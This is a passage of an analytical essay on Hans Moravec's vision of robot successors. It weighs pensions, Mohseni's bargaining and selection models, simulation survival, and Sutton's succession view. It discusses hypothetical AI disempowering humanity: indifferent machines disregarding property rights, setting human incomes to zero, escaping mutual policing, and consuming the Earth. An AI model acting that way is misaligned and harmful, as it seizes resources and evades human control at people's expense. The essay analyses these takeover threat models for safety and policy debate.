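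Moravec's pension would make people more dependent on the government, which would support them instead of living largely off their work as it does now. Moravec cited oil-funded states as a success, but Kulveit and colleagues cite them as evidence that governments with their own income answer less to their citizens. Both views can be right, since several Gulf monarchies give their citizens generous welfare and little political power. Moravec's pensioners would need political power as well as welfare, because they would rely on their votes to keep the pension.

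In *Robot*, Hans Moravec writes that robot industries in a completely free market would bid up the price of matter, energy and space until humans were "squeezed out of existence". He relied on governments to prevent this, perhaps for a long while. The computer scientist Bill Joy quotes the passage in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000).

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, models the problem as a bargain over resources. Let θ be the fraction of its full output that an AI could produce without people, and x the share of resources people need to be as well off as they were before AI. Cooperation is worth a fraction 1 − θ of output to an AI that cares nothing for people, so it will give up at most that share. If it bears no cost when bargaining fails, people can keep their old standard of living only while

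x < 1 − θ

If AI makes the resources people use ten times as productive, people need only a tenth as much. A bargain can then protect people until the AI can produce 90 percent of its output without them. If people could also destroy 5 percent of its output, the bargain could protect them until the AI could produce 95 percent alone. Growth reduces the share of resources people need, but it doesn't give an indifferent AI a reason to keep them. Mohseni mentions the horses and mules of the United States, most of which disappeared after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them.

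The usual answer to this argument is that law would protect people. Mohseni cites Hanson's view that people could live on retirement income from what they own, provided all parties accept the same law. *How to Count AIs* (2026) likewise expects humans to keep the power to vote and regulate AI. But somebody has to enforce the law after people have lost their leverage. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) warns that a sufficiently capable AI could disregard property rights and set human incomes at will, "potentially at zero". In Moravec's scheme, the companies themselves enforce the law, so the pensions, votes and police all depend on the laws built into the machines.

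People might resist before it came to that. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes gradual scenarios for describing a society that slides into catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects the mere prospect of very powerful AI to cause major social conflict, which could divert or reverse the trend. This is a good objection to treating disempowerment as inevitable, but strikes and boycotts work only while someone still needs the people taking part. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) therefore argues that governments should tax AI before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. Moravec's pension would have the best chance if voters secured it early, while their work was still needed.

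### Living on as a simulation

Moravec told Platt that the machines would take an interest in people for the same reason people are interested in the origins of life. In Moravec's 1997 essay, cyberspace records everything it consumes, so people carry on in a simulated world without noticing the change. Later minds use physical traces of the past to bring back the dead.

Recording the living is much more plausible than reviving the dead, because some of the evidence about past lives left the Earth as light, and a wave slower than light can never catch it. Moravec also spoke of re-creating our civilization down to the atom. Memory made of ordinary matter would need many atoms to describe each atom of the original, so his plan needs exotic storage that physics gives little reason to expect.

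A cruder record would need little matter, and running it would need little energy. Moravec estimated that the whole human population, with bodies and surroundings, could be stored in 10^28 bits. At his cautious density of one bit per 100 atoms, this would fit into about 20 tonnes of carbon. If eight billion simulated brains each performed ten trillion operations a second, and each operation erased one bit at room temperature, they would need at least 230 watts. A computer a billion times less efficient would still use only about a millionth of the sunlight that falls on the Earth. A machine that cared only slightly about people might therefore record them and take the planet.

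Whether that would save anyone depends on whether being copied counts as surviving. As a high-school student, Moravec imagined replacing a brain's neurons one at a time with artificial parts that did the same job, and asked when the humanness would disappear. He reasoned that if there is no such moment, a person is a pattern that can move to new hardware. Joy doubted that people who downloaded themselves into machines would still be themselves, or even human.

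The argument is strongest for gradual replacement, because there is only ever one person. A scan can leave the original alive, as it does for the emigrants in Moravec's own plan. There are then two people, and either can die while the other lives. A copy would preserve someone's memories and projects, which may be most of what some people want, but it is much less clear that copying would let the original go on living. No experiment could settle this, because the copy would remember surviving either way.

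Competing machines would also need a reason to run the copies, because programs in a mature cyberspace have to earn the resources they use. Moravec compares a human mind there to a deep-sea diver plodding among acrobatic dolphins. To support itself, it would have to replace more and more of its own workings, until little that was human remained. Most people could therefore survive unchanged only if some richer mind supported them. Historical curiosity might be enough for the machines to keep a record of humanity, but they could do that without running it. Faithful replays would also repeat the wars and plagues, and nobody inside would have agreed to them.

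### Why Moravec thought we are simulated already

Moravec expected the later minds to replay human history an enormous number of times. The original happens at most once, so he concluded that we are almost certainly living in one of the replays. He told Platt that the chance that things are as they seem is "essentially negligible".

The counting works only if the replays take place. Suppose p is the probability that they do, and N is the number of simulated histories for each original. If the simulated people are conscious and their lives feel like ours, the probability that we are among them is

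p × N / (N + 1)

However large N becomes, this cannot exceed p. If p is 50 percent, the lower end of Moravec's estimate for his projection, the chance that we are living in the original world is also about 50 percent.

Moravec could get closer to certainty by adopting the disputed rule that favours hypotheses with more observers. But that rule would favour almost any story with enough simulated people in it, however weak the other evidence for the story. The argument also undermines its own evidence, because Moravec used the physics of this world to calculate what future computers could do. If this world is a simulation, the physics outside it may be quite different.

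### Whether decency would last

Moravec's hopes for people depend on the machines remaining decent. He expected former companies to keep much of corporate law and former humans to stay humane, asking "why choose to become a psychopath?" But he also expected the inbuilt laws to fade in space, and even the machines' basic principles to evolve by Darwinian selection. Decency could then disappear without any machine choosing cruelty, if some lost a rule that held back their growth and then spread faster. Concern for their reputation would not make machines protect people who had nothing to trade, either.

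Mohseni works out when selection removes care for people. Suppose caring machines leave people 5 percent of their resources and indifferent machines leave them nothing. If police machines catch half of the indifferent ones and confiscate a fifth of what each holds, indifferent machines lose 10 percent on average, twice what caring machines give up, and they die out. But if the police come from the same population, they become less reliable as indifference spreads. In this example, indifferent machines take over once they make up more than half the population. Moravec's police clauses have this weakness, because the companies police one another. The free machines in space might have no police at all.

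The speed of selection depends on how much the care slows a machine's growth. Without police, machines that gave up 5 percent of their growth would be behind by a factor of 32 by the time the others had doubled 100 times. Leaving the Earth its sunlight would slow growth far less, because the planet receives only about one two-billionth of the sun's light. Machines that gave up that fraction of their growth would fall behind by less than one part in ten million over the same period. Giving up the planet's matter as well would be a larger sacrifice, but still a small one for machines that can reach other stars.

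Competition alone would therefore not force machines to destroy the Earth, just as it would not force Shulman's Eudaimonians to abandon their plans for happy lives. The online essay *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that a superintelligence that decided to keep humanity could do so as well as the allotted resources permit. The greater dangers are that the machines never cared about humanity, or that most did but could not stop one that didn't.

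### Descendants or replacements

Some of Moravec's contemporaries were appalled. Platt reports that the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum said *Mind Children* was as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*, and that the mathematician Roger Penrose twice wrote "horrific" in an essay on Moravec's ideas. Moravec answered that the robots would be "a continuation of us", and would no more mean our extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of its parents. The comparison leaves out how people would die, since the robots would take the planet apart, whereas children usually just outlive their parents.

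Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, now defends a similar view. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that succession is inevitable because humanity has no single government or shared view, researchers will work out how intelligence operates and go beyond the human level, and the most intelligent agents will gain resources and power over time. He sees this as a great transition for the universe, from beings that copy themselves without understanding how they work to beings designed by other minds. He thinks people can choose to regard the machines as their offspring and should be proud of them. He would try to give them good values, as parents do, without expecting to control what they become.

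Whether this would be a loss depends largely on whether the successors would be conscious. Moravec told Platt that if a robot claimed to be conscious and seemed so, nobody could prove otherwise. Penrose has argued elsewhere that computation alone cannot produce consciousness. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom worried that even if machines began as conscious copies of people, competition might lead them to replace parts of their minds with more efficient modules until no conscious being was left. Play, art and love might also disappear if they gave no competitive advantage. The result could be a highly productive civilization that contained nothing of value. Moravec's picture, in which human minds have to streamline themselves to earn a living, makes this worry more serious. Selection acts on what a machine does, so it would preserve consciousness only if consciousness were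 useful or came along with something that was.

Conscious machines could still care about things that people would find worthless. Moravec expected them to keep many human values because their development would start from human programming. Joy thought it far more likely that they would "in no sense be our children". The analogy with children is weakest on this point, because parents and children share an evolved human nature, while a machine would share only what its builders managed to put into it. Sutton accepts that successors will change, as people accept that their grandchildren will live differently. He and Joy might agree about a successor that loved music and hated cruelty, but would probably disagree about how confident anyone should be of getting one.

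Moravec gave two conflicting answers about consent. He told Platt that progress would come through the free market, where people could choose whether to buy a household robot. He also said that progress is "inflicted on people", as evolution is. Someone who buys a robot to clean the house has not agreed to let machines consume the Earth, and people who never bought one would lose the planet too. Even if Sutton is right that the outcome is inevitable, that would not mean people had consented to it, and it could still be a loss.

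People disagree most sharply about whether those alive now have a prior claim. *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, also on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, quotes an account of an argument between Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, and Elon Musk. Page expected many kinds of intelligence to compete for resources and the best to win, and he called Musk a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that both living people and the long-term future matter, and that holding off on superintelligence serves both.

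A century's delay would put only about one part in fifty million of the reachable galaxies out of range, which supports their case. Someone who cared only about the distant future should accept that loss for even a slight improvement in the odds of conscious successors with good values. The better argument for haste is that advanced machines might save people who would otherwise die of old age during the delay. But that argument depends on giving special weight to people alive now, which is the preference Page objected to.
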